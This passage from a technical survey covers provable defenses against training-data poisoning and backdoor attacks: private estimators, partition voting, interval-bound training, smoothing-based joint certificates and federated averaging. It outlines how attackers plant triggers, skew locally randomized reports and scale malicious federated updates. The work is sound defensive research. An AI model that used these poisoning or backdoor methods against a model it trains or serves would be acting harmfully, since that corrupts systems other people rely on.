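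$$e^{-K\varepsilon/2}\left(\frac{R}{\alpha_0}+1\right)^{d}.$$

Setting this equal to β gives the number of corruptions that the robust estimator has to tolerate:

$$K=\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\ln\left(\frac{R}{\alpha_0}+1\right)+\ln\frac1\beta\right).$$

Asi and colleagues prove that if the robust estimator has error α under K corruptions with probability 1 − β, then the private estimator has error at most 4α with probability 1 − 2β. For ε = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁶ and R/α₀ = 1,000, K is 415 in one dimension and about 14,100 in 100 dimensions.

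### What each conversion loses

Deriving robustness from privacy loses no accuracy, but it guarantees tolerance of only ln(1/β)/ε corrupted records, whereas the median of well-behaved data can withstand the corruption of almost half the records. Making a robust estimator private multiplies its error by up to four and requires it to tolerate a number of corruptions that grows with the dimension. Converting in both directions loses much of the original guarantee. If a hundred-dimensional estimator that tolerates 14,100 corruptions is made private at ε = 0.1, the privacy proof alone guarantees that the failure probability stays below one half for only up to 124 corruptions, the same number as in one dimension.

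The converted estimator is probably much more robust than its privacy guarantee implies. Hopkins and colleagues note that a similar accuracy proof works when the data are already contaminated, so the converted estimator keeps much of the original estimator's robustness.

In one dimension, Asi and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best error of any ε-private estimator matches, up to constant factors, the best error of any estimator that tolerates about ln(n)/ε corruptions. Earlier general conversions, including Propose-Test-Release, gave errors larger by a factor of about 1/ε. In d dimensions, the match holds only up to a factor of roughly d. Hopkins and colleagues give an example where the general analysis overestimates the number of records needed. When every coordinate of a Gaussian mean must be estimated to within α, the general bound includes a term d/(αε), which a closer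 analysis replaces with smaller terms.

Speed is the other loss. The scores range over all possible answers, and computing even one may mean searching over all ways of changing the data. For some problems Hopkins and colleagues get around this with robust estimators based on the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the search with a convex optimization problem. Their estimator for the mean of a Gaussian runs in polynomial time, is ε-private and tolerates a constant share η of corrupted records at the price of an added error of about η. Up to logarithmic factors it needs

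$$n\approx\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha^2}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\beta)}{\alpha\varepsilon}+\frac{d\ln R}{\varepsilon}$$

records, which is close to the minimum for any private estimator, fast or slow.

These conversions estimate a parameter of the population the records came from. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the principle to statistics of the records themselves, such as their average. These statistics are harder to estimate privately because there is no sampling error to make the error added by privacy negligible in comparison.

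### When users add their own noise

So far a trusted party has held the records and added the noise. In local differential privacy, each user's device randomizes the data before sending it, so nobody else sees the raw data. Google and Apple have both deployed such systems. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that this local randomization makes estimates much easier to distort.

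The classic local method is randomized response. Each user holds a value of +1 or −1, reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 0.1 the truthful share is 52.5%, so the reports are almost pure noise. To recover the average, the server has to multiply every report by

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\approx 20.$$

Suppose a million users are evenly split, so that the true average is 0, and an attacker controls a random 1% of them. If these 10,000 users all claim to hold +1 but randomize honestly, the estimate moves to about 0.01. If they skip the randomization and send +1, it moves to about 0.20, which is ten times the standard deviation of the honest noise. An attacker who controls 5% of the users can move the estimate to about 1, making an evenly split population look unanimous.

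The failure-probability theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only users who lie about their data. The privacy definition compares different inputs to the same randomizer, but a user who sends a chosen report replaces the randomizer and so removes the noise the proof depends on.

Nor can a cleverer server repair the damage. Cheu and colleagues prove this for every local protocol in which each user sends a single message. Any ε-private way of randomizing one bit is equivalent to randomized response followed by some further processing, so an attack on randomized response carries over to all of them. They then compare an attacked population whose true average is 0 with an honest one whose average is

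$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\left(\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 6}{n}}\right),$$

where k is the number of corrupted users. In the example this is 0.24. The reports from the two populations look so alike that any protocol must, in at least one of the two cases, be off by 0.12 or more with probability at least 1/78. That probability is small, but it holds for every possible method of filtering out suspicious reports.

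The damage is greater when each user holds one of many possible values, such as a word from a d-word dictionary. The table gives the rates Cheu and colleagues derive for the best protocols, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Quantity to estimate | Error with honest users | Added by k false inputs | Added by k chosen reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of single bits | 1/(ε√n) | k/n | k/(εn) |
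| Average of vectors of length at most 1 | √d/(ε√n) | k/n | k/(εn) |
| Frequencies of d words, errors summed over all words | d/(ε√n) | k/n | k√d/(εn) |

An attacker who controls about ε/√d of the users can make an estimate of d word frequencies useless. With 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of one user in a thousand. If every user sends one randomized bit per word, an attacker who controls k of the n users can add an error of kd/(εn). This is √d times the error an attacker can add under the best protocols, which are no more private. Those protocols use shared public randomness to shrink each report to a single bit, so a corrupted user has less to manipulate.

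Cheu and colleagues recommend either verifying that devices randomize correctly or using cryptography to imitate a trusted server. If a trusted server added the noise itself, the 10,000 corrupted users could move the average only to about 0.01, and the noise at ε = 0.1 would be around 0.00002.

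## Partitioned ensembles and interval bounds: limiting sensitivity without noise

Sensitivity bounds can certify a learner without noise, but it is hard to compute how much one record changes a trained neural network. One approach builds the learner from many small models, so that each record can affect only one of them. Another trains a single model and, during training, computes a range for each weight that contains every value poisoning could have given it.

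### Voting across partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into m disjoint partitions, trains one model on each, and returns the class with the most votes. It assigns each record to a partition by hashing the record's contents to a number and taking the remainder after division by m. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values.

Adding or deleting a record changes one partition and therefore at most one model, so k changes alter at most k votes. The worst that an altered vote can do is move from the leading class A to a rival B, which narrows the gap between them by 2. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of votes, the prediction stays the same as long as, for every rival B,

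$$k\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t_B}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where t_B is 1 if B would win a tie against A and 0 if it would lose.

Suppose the models trained on 50 partitions vote 40 to 10 for class A over class B. Changing 15 votes can at worst produce a tie at 25 each, while changing 16 could give B a majority of 26 to 24. The certified radius is therefore 15 if A wins ties and 14 if it doesn't. Replacing a record may delete it from one partition and add its substitute to another, so a radius of 15 covers only 7 replacements. Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most 25, because 25 altered votes are enough for a tie, so the provider needs more partitions to certify a larger radius.

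The proof assumes that an attacker who changes even one record in a partition controls the vote of the model trained on it. This is conservative, since a single forged photograph among a thousand genuine ones may barely affect the model.

All of this depends on the other votes staying exactly as they were. If training used fresh random numbers each time, a model could change its vote even though its partition had not changed. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the random seed for each partition and sort the records before training, so that their original order makes no difference. The hash must also depend only on the record itself. If records went to partitions by their position in a list, inserting one at the top would move all the others. Statistics shared across partitions would also let one record influence every model. The code that Levine and Feizi adapted normalized images with constants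 computed from the whole training set, so they changed it to use each partition's own constants.

The table shows their results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The median radius is the largest k at which the ensemble classifies at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate.

| Data set (records) | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
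|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 partitions, each MNIST model learns from about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote classifies 93% of test images correctly. CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. Going from 50 partitions to 250 raises the cap on the radius from 25 to 125 but lowers the median radius, because the weaker models agree less often.

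The certificates are larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, without labels, and use its own partition only for the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, this version reaches a median radius of 392 flipped labels at 89% clean accuracy.

The radius grows with the data set, unlike a group privacy bound at fixed ε. If 1,000 records are enough for a usable model, 50,000 records fill 50 partitions and a million fill 1,000. With 1,000 partitions, an 80% to 20% vote has a radius of about 300. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean records, no learner can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient model is optimal up to a constant factor. COPA applies the same partitioning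 to reinforcement learning.

### Letting models share records

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces finite aggregation, which uses each record in several models. It splits the data into md partitions instead of m and sends each partition to d of md models, so every model still trains on about 1/m of the data. One record can now affect d of the md models, which is the same share of the vote as before. This helps because some of those d models already vote for the rival class, so the attacker gains nothing by controlling them.

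With m = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models. If they voted 640 to 160 and the two groups were spread evenly, each record would reach about 13 supporters of the leading class, and the radius would be 18 instead of 15. In practice an attacker can target partitions that reach more supporters, so the gain is smaller. The provider also has to train 16 times as many models.

Bagging trains each model on an independent random sample of the records. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging's guarantees as probabilistic. If every model gets 1,000 of 50,000 records, the probability that a sample contains none of k replaced records is about 0.98^k. Only models trained on the other samples can change their vote. If models trained on 80% of all possible samples vote for one class and the other 20% vote for another, the prediction is safe as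 long as fewer than 30% of the samples contain a replaced record, which holds up to k = 17.

But the provider can't train a model on every possible sample, so it has to estimate the 80% and 20% from a limited number of models. The certificate may therefore be wrong with some small probability, and allowing for that error reduces the radius. Levine and Feizi note that the bagging certificates published at about the same time as theirs had smaller medians on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

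### Carrying an interval through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single model trained by ordinary gradient descent. For each weight, its method, abstract gradient training, keeps an interval containing every value the attacker could have caused. The initial weights are fixed, so every interval starts with zero width.

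For each record in a batch, the algorithm runs the network on intervals instead of numbers. For example, the sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7], and their product is [3, 10]. The algorithm uses this arithmetic in the forward and backward passes to compute a lower bound δ_L and an upper bound δ_U on each component of the record's gradient. These bounds hold for all weights within the current intervals, so they account for poisoning in earlier batches.

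The current batch may contain poisoned records too. If the attacker can shift a record's features or label by a limited amount, a second pass that also puts intervals around the features and label gives wider bounds, δ̃_L and δ̃_U. The algorithm then adds the k largest possible increases to the clean bounds. For a batch of b records, the upper bound on the average gradient is

$$\Delta_U=\frac1b\left(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_U^{(i)}+\text{the }k\text{ largest values of }\big(\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\big)\right),$$

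and the lower bound Δ_L mirrors it. With learning rate α, each weight's interval becomes

$$[\theta_L,\theta_U]\;\leftarrow\;[\theta_L-\alpha\Delta_U,\;\theta_U-\alpha\Delta_L].$$

An attacker who can write any record could produce an arbitrarily large gradient. Against this attacker, training has to clip every component of each record's gradient to between −κ and κ. The upper bound then replaces the k smallest per-record bounds with κ. Suppose a batch has 100 records, each with a gradient of 0.2 for some weight, and κ = 1, k = 5 and α = 0.1. The average gradient lies between 0.14 and 0.24, so a weight that starts at 0 ends the step between −0.024 and −0.014. Without poisoning, it would end at −0.020.

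After the last step, the algorithm runs a test input through the network with the final weight intervals, which gives an interval for each class's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

### Where the intervals become too wide

The update rule widens each interval by α(Δ_U − Δ_L) at every step, so the interval can never shrink. In real training, the effect of poisoning often does shrink. Suppose a model estimates an average by minimizing (θ − y)², with α = 0.1. If one poisoned batch shifts θ, each later clean step multiplies the shift by 0.8, and about 1% of it remains after 20 steps. Over the same 20 steps, the interval grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, to 38 times its original width, because interval arithmetic lets θ and its gradient vary independently.

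The algorithm adds slack in two other ways. It picks the worst k records separately for each weight, but a real attacker has to choose the same k for all of them. It also allows for k poisoned records in every batch, because all k could fall into any one batch, even though the certificate covers only k in the whole data set.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured how loose the interval bounds were in total on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained a model with ten weights on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. The interval widths added up to 339.7, compared with 15.3 from an exact optimization over the whole training run. Trying every possible flip confirmed the exact bound for each weight. The exact method took 54 minutes, while computing the intervals took two seconds. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025)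 also use this kind of exact optimization to get tighter deterministic bounds.

On larger problems, Sosnin and colleagues used only the intervals, with short training runs and large batches:

- **MNIST, flipped labels.** A linear classifier took three steps, each on all 60,000 records. Its certified accuracy was below that of partition voting at every number of flips tested. Computing the bounds took seconds, compared with about 20 hours for 3,000 partition models.
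- **Retinal scans.** The last layer of a pre-trained network learned to recognize an additional disease from batches of 6,000 scans. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy of the network before this extra training. Small changes to the pixels of about 500 scans were enough to bring it below that level.
- **Household electricity use.** With two million records and batches of 10,000, the bound on a small network's error remained informative even when the attacker could alter every record slightly.
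- **Steering angles.** For a driving network with up to 300 altered labels, the error bound depended heavily on how far each label could move.

The budgets in these four experiments look large compared with those of partition voting, but they cover wrong labels or small changes, not arbitrary forged records. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes over the data. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. So did classifiers with many classes, because the interval bounds on their usual loss function are loose. Training a large network from scratch over thousands of steps is far outside the range of these experiments.

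### Deletion requests and private predictions

The same method can also bound the effect of removing records. If a user asks a company to delete their data, the company may have to retrain. For up to k deletions, the upper bound on the average gradient leaves out the k smallest terms and averages the rest. This calculation needs no clipping, and Sosnin and colleagues got tighter bounds for deletions than for any other kind of change they tried.

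A company could use the certificate to answer queries while it waits to retrain. If the certificate shows that removing any k records would not change a prediction, retraining without those records would give the same answer. The model's weights still reflect the deleted data, though, so this does not meet the usual definitions of machine unlearning, which concern the model itself.

The bounds also help with private prediction, where the provider keeps the model secret and adds noise to each answer. For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, the worst-case sensitivity is 1, and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε makes an answer ε-private. At ε = 2, this noise flips the answer 18% of the time, even for inputs where no single record could change the prediction.

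Smooth sensitivity, a refinement from 2007, allows less noise when many records would have to change before any single record could affect the prediction. If replacing up to k records cannot change the prediction, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk), where β can be as large as ε/6. The provider adds noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails than a Laplace distribution, with scale 6e^(−βk)/ε. At ε = 2 and k = 15, the scale is 0.02 and the noise flips the answer about 1.3% of the time.

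The amount of noise now depends on the data, so it must not reveal a record either. The proof requires that changing one record change the noise scale by a factor of at most e^β, and thus the certified radius by at most 1. The intervals satisfy this if the provider tests every value of k in turn, because the intervals for k replacements around one data set contain those for k − 1 replacements around its neighbor.

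Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and film reviews. Its accuracy stayed close to that of noise-free answers at ε values up to ten times smaller than those needed with the standard noise. Each answer adds its own ε, however, so the total still grows large when a provider answers many queries.

### What is certain about a single trained model

| | Partition voting | Interval bounds | Differential privacy |
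|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | m models, each on 1/m of the data | One model plus a bounding run for each k, with modest overhead | One noisy model, or many for a pointwise certificate |
| Change to training | Split data, fixed seeds, sorted records | Fixed seeds and order; clipping against arbitrary records | Clipping or another sensitivity limit, plus noise |
| Guarantee | The deployed ensemble's label stays the same | The deployed model's label stays the same | Probabilities over training runs change by a limited factor |
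| Attacker knows the random numbers | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

The guarantee matters most to a company that trains only once. With a deterministic certificate of radius 10, poisoning within that radius cannot change the label given by the model the company deploys. The group privacy certificate in the earlier example had the same radius but did not rule out such a change.

Interval bounds give this certainty only if every unaltered record keeps its place in its batch. If an attacker inserts one record near the start of a file, all later records could move into different batches, and the proof would no longer apply. Partition voting avoids this problem because the insertion reorders records only within one partition, whose vote is already counted as corrupted. Neither proof covers a learning rate or other setting that an engineer chose by looking at the poisoned data.

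Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, keep the randomness of ordinary training and certify that accuracy stays above a threshold with probability at least p. They look for a function of the weights that starts at or below 1 − p, does not increase on average during training, and is at least 1 wherever the accuracy is too low. The probability that the weights end up in that region is then at most 1 − p. The attacker's budget is the total size of the changes to the data, not the number of records, so the certified radii are not comparable with k.

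In a backdoor attack, like the one on the decision trees, the attacker also alters the test input. The partition certificate still proves that poisoning did not change the vote on a given altered image. It gives no protection if models trained on clean data would also have misclassified that image, so some defenses combine partitioning with noise on the test input.

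## Backdoor attacks: certificates covering training data and test input together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training records that tie a trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a small pattern of pixels, to a chosen class. Later the attacker adds the trigger to an input that belongs in a different class. In the spam example, the forty mislabelled messages would all contain the same meaningless string, and so would next week's pharmacy advertisement. The filter classifies mail without the string as usual, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the attack.

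The prediction on input x after training on D is g(D, x), and the attacker's versions of D and x are D̃ and x̃. The provider needs g(D̃, x̃) = g(D, x). As with partition voting, a training-data certificate proves only that g(D̃, x̃) = g(D, x̃), which does not help if the trigger alone would change the prediction of a model trained on D.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) certifies the weaker of these statements, that the model predicts what it would have predicted after clean training. The method adds noise to every training record and combines the predictions of many models by vote. Its certificates covered over 23% of backdoored test images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 12% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than 3%.

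### Randomized smoothing as a privacy mechanism

*RAB* is an application of randomized smoothing, a method that researchers first used against altered test inputs. To classify an image, the provider adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of it, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. An attacker who changes the image by a Euclidean length r only shifts the bell curve from which the copies come. A class with probability p keeps a probability of at least

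$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A class with 90% of the votes therefore keeps a majority as long as r is below 1.28σ.

The noisy copy is also the output of a Gaussian mechanism. The only difference from the usual privacy setting is that neighboring inputs are two images at most r apart instead of two data sets that differ in one record. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use this to treat training and prediction as two randomized steps. Training produces a random model, and prediction produces a noisy copy of the test input. The predicted class depends only on this pair, so by post-processing, a privacy guarantee for the pair also covers the class.

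The two steps use different kinds of noise, and a single (ε, δ) pair for each would give a loose total. Saxena and colleagues instead use the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\sup_{X\sim X'}\int\big(p_X(y)-e^{\varepsilon}p_{X'}(y)\big)_+\,dy.$$

Here p_X is the density of the output on input X, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. For a normal distribution shifted by r standard deviations, the profile is Φ(r/2 − ε/r) − e^ε Φ(−r/2 − ε/r).

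To compose profiles, Saxena and colleagues find a dominating pair for each step, meaning two fixed distributions P and Q that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs on any two neighboring inputs. The privacy loss L is the logarithm of P(y)/Q(y), with y drawn at random from P, and it determines the profile through δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−L))₊]. Probability ratios of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the distribution of the total loss is a convolution that a computer can evaluate on a grid for any mixture of steps. The researchers do this with Google's differential privacy library, which returns an upper bound on the true profile.

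### The robustness condition

Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, both for the training data and test input that the provider received. Let i index the kinds of attack within the budget, each with its own profile δᵢ. Saxena and colleagues prove that the prediction stays the same if, for every i,

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\big)>1.$$

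The first term is the lowest probability that the attack can leave the top class. It comes from rearranging the definition of privacy, p₁ ≤ e^ε p₁′ + δ(ε), to isolate p₁′, the probability after the attack. Every ε gives a valid bound, so the proof can use the tightest. The second term comes from applying the same step to the event "any class except the runner-up", so one minus this term is the highest probability that the runner-up can reach. The condition requires the top class's lowest probability to exceed the runner-up's highest.

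For a purely ε-private learner and k changed records, group privacy gives δ(kε) = 0. The maximum also runs over negative values, and reversing the roles of the two data sets gives δ(−kε) ≤ 1 − e^(−kε). Putting kε into the first term and −kε into the second turns the condition into

$$e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1+1-e^{k\varepsilon}p_2>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_1>e^{2k\varepsilon}p_2,$$

which is the simple test for pure privacy. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that test certified ten changes. The full condition certifies twelve. It can also use −kε in the first term, which bounds the top class from the other side: all the other classes together start at 0.2 and can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

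### Why additions and deletions need separate profiles

An attacker who may add or delete up to 100 records can split that budget in 101 ways, from 100 additions to 100 deletions. DP-SGD includes each record in a batch with probability γ and shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, the clipping length. Each included record therefore shifts the noisy gradient sum by at most one clipping length. Deleted records can cause these shifts only in the clean run, and added records only in the poisoned run, so attacks that only delete have different profiles from attacks that only add.

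Each split of the budget is checked against its own profile, which takes R + 1 checks for a budget of R. A single profile for the whole budget would have to take the largest δ over all splits at each ε. It would therefore describe an attacker who deletes records at one ε and adds them at another, although a real attacker submits only one data set. With separate checks, the certificate for DP-SGD is tight for a provider who knows nothing about the model except its class probabilities.

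Saxena and colleagues illustrate the gain from splitting using a noise multiplier (the noise relative to the clipping length) of 0.05, but their experiments use a multiplier of 3. They note that with this much noise, each DP-SGD step behaves almost like a plain Gaussian mechanism, for which all splits of the same budget have the same profile. Splitting therefore probably adds little to their measured results.

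### Experiments with noisy gradients and with partitions

Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 image network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. For poisoning alone, their certificate gave higher certified accuracy (the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certificate) than an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023.

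They also found an error in the 2023 proof. It assumed that one record can move the gradient sum by at most one clipping length, but it used the same limit for r records together, which can move the sum by up to r clipping lengths. The corrected proof is valid, but its bound is very loose because it treats every batch with at least one poisoned record as if it contained all of them. With 30 poisoned records among CIFAR-10's 50,000, about 7.4% of batches contain at least one. The new analysis weights each possible number of poisoned records in a batch by its probability.

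Under the Gaussian approximation, R changed records shift the outcome by about 0.048R standard deviations after eight passes over CIFAR-10 with these settings. A class that wins 90% to 10% is then safe against 26 additions or deletions. Four times as many passes would halve this to 13, because the shift grows with the square root of the number of passes.

Suppose the attacker also adds a trigger to the test image, with length equal to one standard deviation of the noise on that image. In the composed mechanism, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts from the training changes and the trigger, so the same 90% vote is certified against 16 training changes. Chaining separate training and input certificates would require adding the two shifts directly, which would reduce the number of certified changes to 5.

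The drawback is that the method needs many models. To show with 99.9% confidence that a class has at least 99% of the votes, a provider needs 688 privately trained models that all agree. Saxena and colleagues point out that this work is done offline and in parallel.

Partition voting needs far fewer models. To fit it into the framework, they imagine that the provider picks one of N partitions at random and uses the model trained on it. If at most R partitions contain changes and the noise on the test input has profile δ_b, the composed profile is

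$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

The chosen partition is corrupt with probability R/N, and in that case the proof guarantees nothing. Otherwise the attacker can affect the prediction only through the trigger. In the earlier example, 50 partitions voted 40 to 10. If they vote the same way on noisy copies of an image, a trigger half as long as the noise's standard deviation reduces the certified radius from 14 or 15 to 7.

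The theorem counts a replacement as one change, but with hashed partitions it can still count as two, as Rose and Oprea note.

Saxena and colleagues computed joint certificates for both kinds of training, with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 on MNIST.

### Noise on the data instead of the learner

Rose and Oprea obtain joint certificates without a private learner. Their method draws a random sample of b training records with replacement and adds noise to the features and optionally to the labels. It then trains an ordinary network on the result and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. Repeating this gives thousands of votes.

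The attack budget has four parts: the number k of altered records, the largest change to each record's features, the permitted change to its label, and the largest change to the test input. Earlier work usually reported a single radius. With four separate limits, a provider can see how a longer trigger reduces the number of poisoned records that the certificate covers.

The proof bounds the difference between the clean and poisoned distributions of noisy data by f-divergences,

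$$D_f(\mu\|\nu)=\mathbb E_{\nu}\left[f\left(\frac{\mu(y)}{\nu(y)}\right)\right],$$

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Taking f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any event can differ. Other choices of f give the values of the privacy profile. A small optimization problem then searches for vote shares that satisfy all the divergence bounds but put the runner-up level with the top class. If the search finds none, the certificate holds.

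There are n^b ways to draw b records from n with replacement, too many to check. But with Gaussian noise, only the number s of poisoned records in the sample matters. If the attacker moves each poisoned record by at most e and the test input by at most t, the combined shift is at most √(se² + t²)/σ standard deviations. Averaging the divergence over the binomial distribution of s requires only b + 1 terms.

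One of their MNIST settings has b = 300, σ = 1 and e = t = 1. The trigger alone gives a total variation distance of 0.38. Poisoning 60 of the 60,000 records raises the bound only to 0.42, because about three quarters of the samples contain no poisoned record. If every model trained on the full noisy data set, as in *RAB*, the combined shift would be 7.8 standard deviations and the distance would exceed 0.999, so nothing could be certified.

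The experiments show the same contrast. On a two-class version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, *RAB* had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5% poisoned records, or 65 of 13,007. Rose and Oprea's method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned, or 260 records. That is a large improvement, but here too, always guessing the same digit would be right about half the time. Unlike the spammer, the attacker in these backdoor experiments changed no labels. In separate tests without a trigger, adding noise to the labels helped only on two-class tasks, where it extended the certified radius to 3.5% of the ones-and-sevens set.

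The framework exactly reproduces several earlier certificates, including those for bagging under replacement and for BagFlip, a 2022 defense that combines bagging with random flips of pixel values. It also yields the profile for partitions with a noisy test input. Rose and Oprea show that BagFlip's proof treats the identities of the sampled records as available to the learner. BagFlip's models do not use this information, so they may be more robust than their certificate guarantees.

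Rose and Oprea's attacker can only replace records, so the proof covers the spammer's forty messages if they replace forty honest ones, but not if they are added to the training set.

### How large an alteration each proof allows

| Method | Changes to training data | Limit on each altered record |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, noisy test input | Additions and deletions | None |
| Partition voting, noisy test input | Additions and deletions; a replacement may count twice | None |
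| DP-SGD with noisy training images | Changes to existing records | Euclidean length |
| *RAB* | Changes to existing records | Only the total length over all records |
| Bagging with noisy data | Replacements | Chosen by the provider, for features and labels separately |

DP-SGD needs no limit on the contents of a record because clipping already limits each record's effect. For a weaker attacker who can only make small changes to existing training images, Saxena and colleagues also add noise to those images. This multiplies the profile by the total variation distance between the noisy versions of the original and altered records. They state this factor for a change of length r, but when K records each change by r, the factor must use the combined length, r√K. For 25 images that each change by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the factor is 0.38, while using r alone would give 0.08.

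Limiting how far an attacker can change each record helps only when the limit is tight. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea certified robustness to substantially more poisoned records when each could move by at most 1 than when the attacker could rewrite them freely. At a limit of 2, the advantage almost disappeared. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 can turn one black pixel white, and a change of length 2 can add a white two-by-two square to a black background.

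Every joint certificate here must limit how much the trigger changes the test input, because an attacker who could rewrite the input completely could submit an image of another class. For small, conspicuous patches, a limit on the number of changed pixels fits better than a limit on the perturbation's length. Rose and Oprea's framework also allows a pixel limit, using noise that randomly flips pixel values, as in BagFlip.

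## Federated learning: counting users instead of examples

A provider that trains on its own servers can at least inspect its training records. In federated learning, the records stay with the users. Suppose the mail provider doesn't want to collect its customers' messages. It sends the current spam filter to a random selection of phones, and each phone trains the filter on its owner's mail and returns an update, the resulting change in the weights. The server averages the updates, adds the average to its model and starts the next round:

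$$w_t=w_{t-1}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Delta w_t^i.$$

Here m is the number of phones in the round and Δwᵗⁱ is the update from phone i. This procedure is usually called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

The server can't check an update against the data behind it, so a spammer who controls a phone can skip training and send any list of numbers of the right length. If 20 phones take part and the spammer multiplies a malicious update by 20, averaging brings it back to its original size, and it can overwrite the model. An attacker can gain this control by registering fake users or taking over real ones, as Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) note in *CARVY-FL*.

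### Who clips and who adds the noise

Xie and colleagues prove certificates for two choices of record: a user, with everything that user contributes, or a single training example.

For users they take DP-FedAvg, an algorithm from earlier work on language models with millions of users. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold S, sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σS to every weight and divides by m. In one of the MNIST settings, S is 0.7, σ is 1.8 and 20 users take part in each round. One user can then move the average by at most 0.035, while the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.063. Multiplying an update by 20 no longer helps the attacker. (A method for reinforcement learning reuses this algorithm with trajectories in place of users.)

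For example-level privacy, each phone runs DP-SGD on its own data, clipping every example's gradient and adding noise at every local step. The server only averages the results. An altered example belongs to one user, so the system's ε is the largest ε accumulated by any single user.

| | User-level privacy | Example-level privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who clips | The server, once per user and round | Each user's device, once per example and step |
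| Who adds noise | The server | Each user's device |
| Who must follow the protocol | The server | Every user's device |
| What the server sees | Every user's exact update | Only noisy updates |
| What the attacker may do | Send any update | Alter training examples only |

The user-level proof makes no assumptions about users' behavior. It also covers attackers who adapt each update to the models they have already received, because the privacy accounting allows later rounds to depend on earlier ones.

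The example-level proof assumes that even malicious users clip and add noise correctly. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because phones often run a fixed program that the user doesn't write. If an attacker can change the program, the proof fails for the same reason that such proofs fail for private surveys with locally added noise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that malicious users can plant effective backdoors in such systems by replacing the required noise with their own.

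### How many adversaries the certificate allows

Both kinds of privacy lead to the same two certificates, with k counting users in one case and examples in the other. The first guarantees an unchanged prediction. The earlier test for this, F_A > e^(2kε) F_B, assumed δ = 0, which doesn't hold for Gaussian noise. For δ above zero, write δ_k = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for the group privacy term. After k changes, the top class keeps an average confidence of at least e^(−kε)(F_A − δ_k), and the runner-up reaches at most e^(kε)F_B + δ_k. Requiring the first to exceed the second and solving for k gives k < K, where

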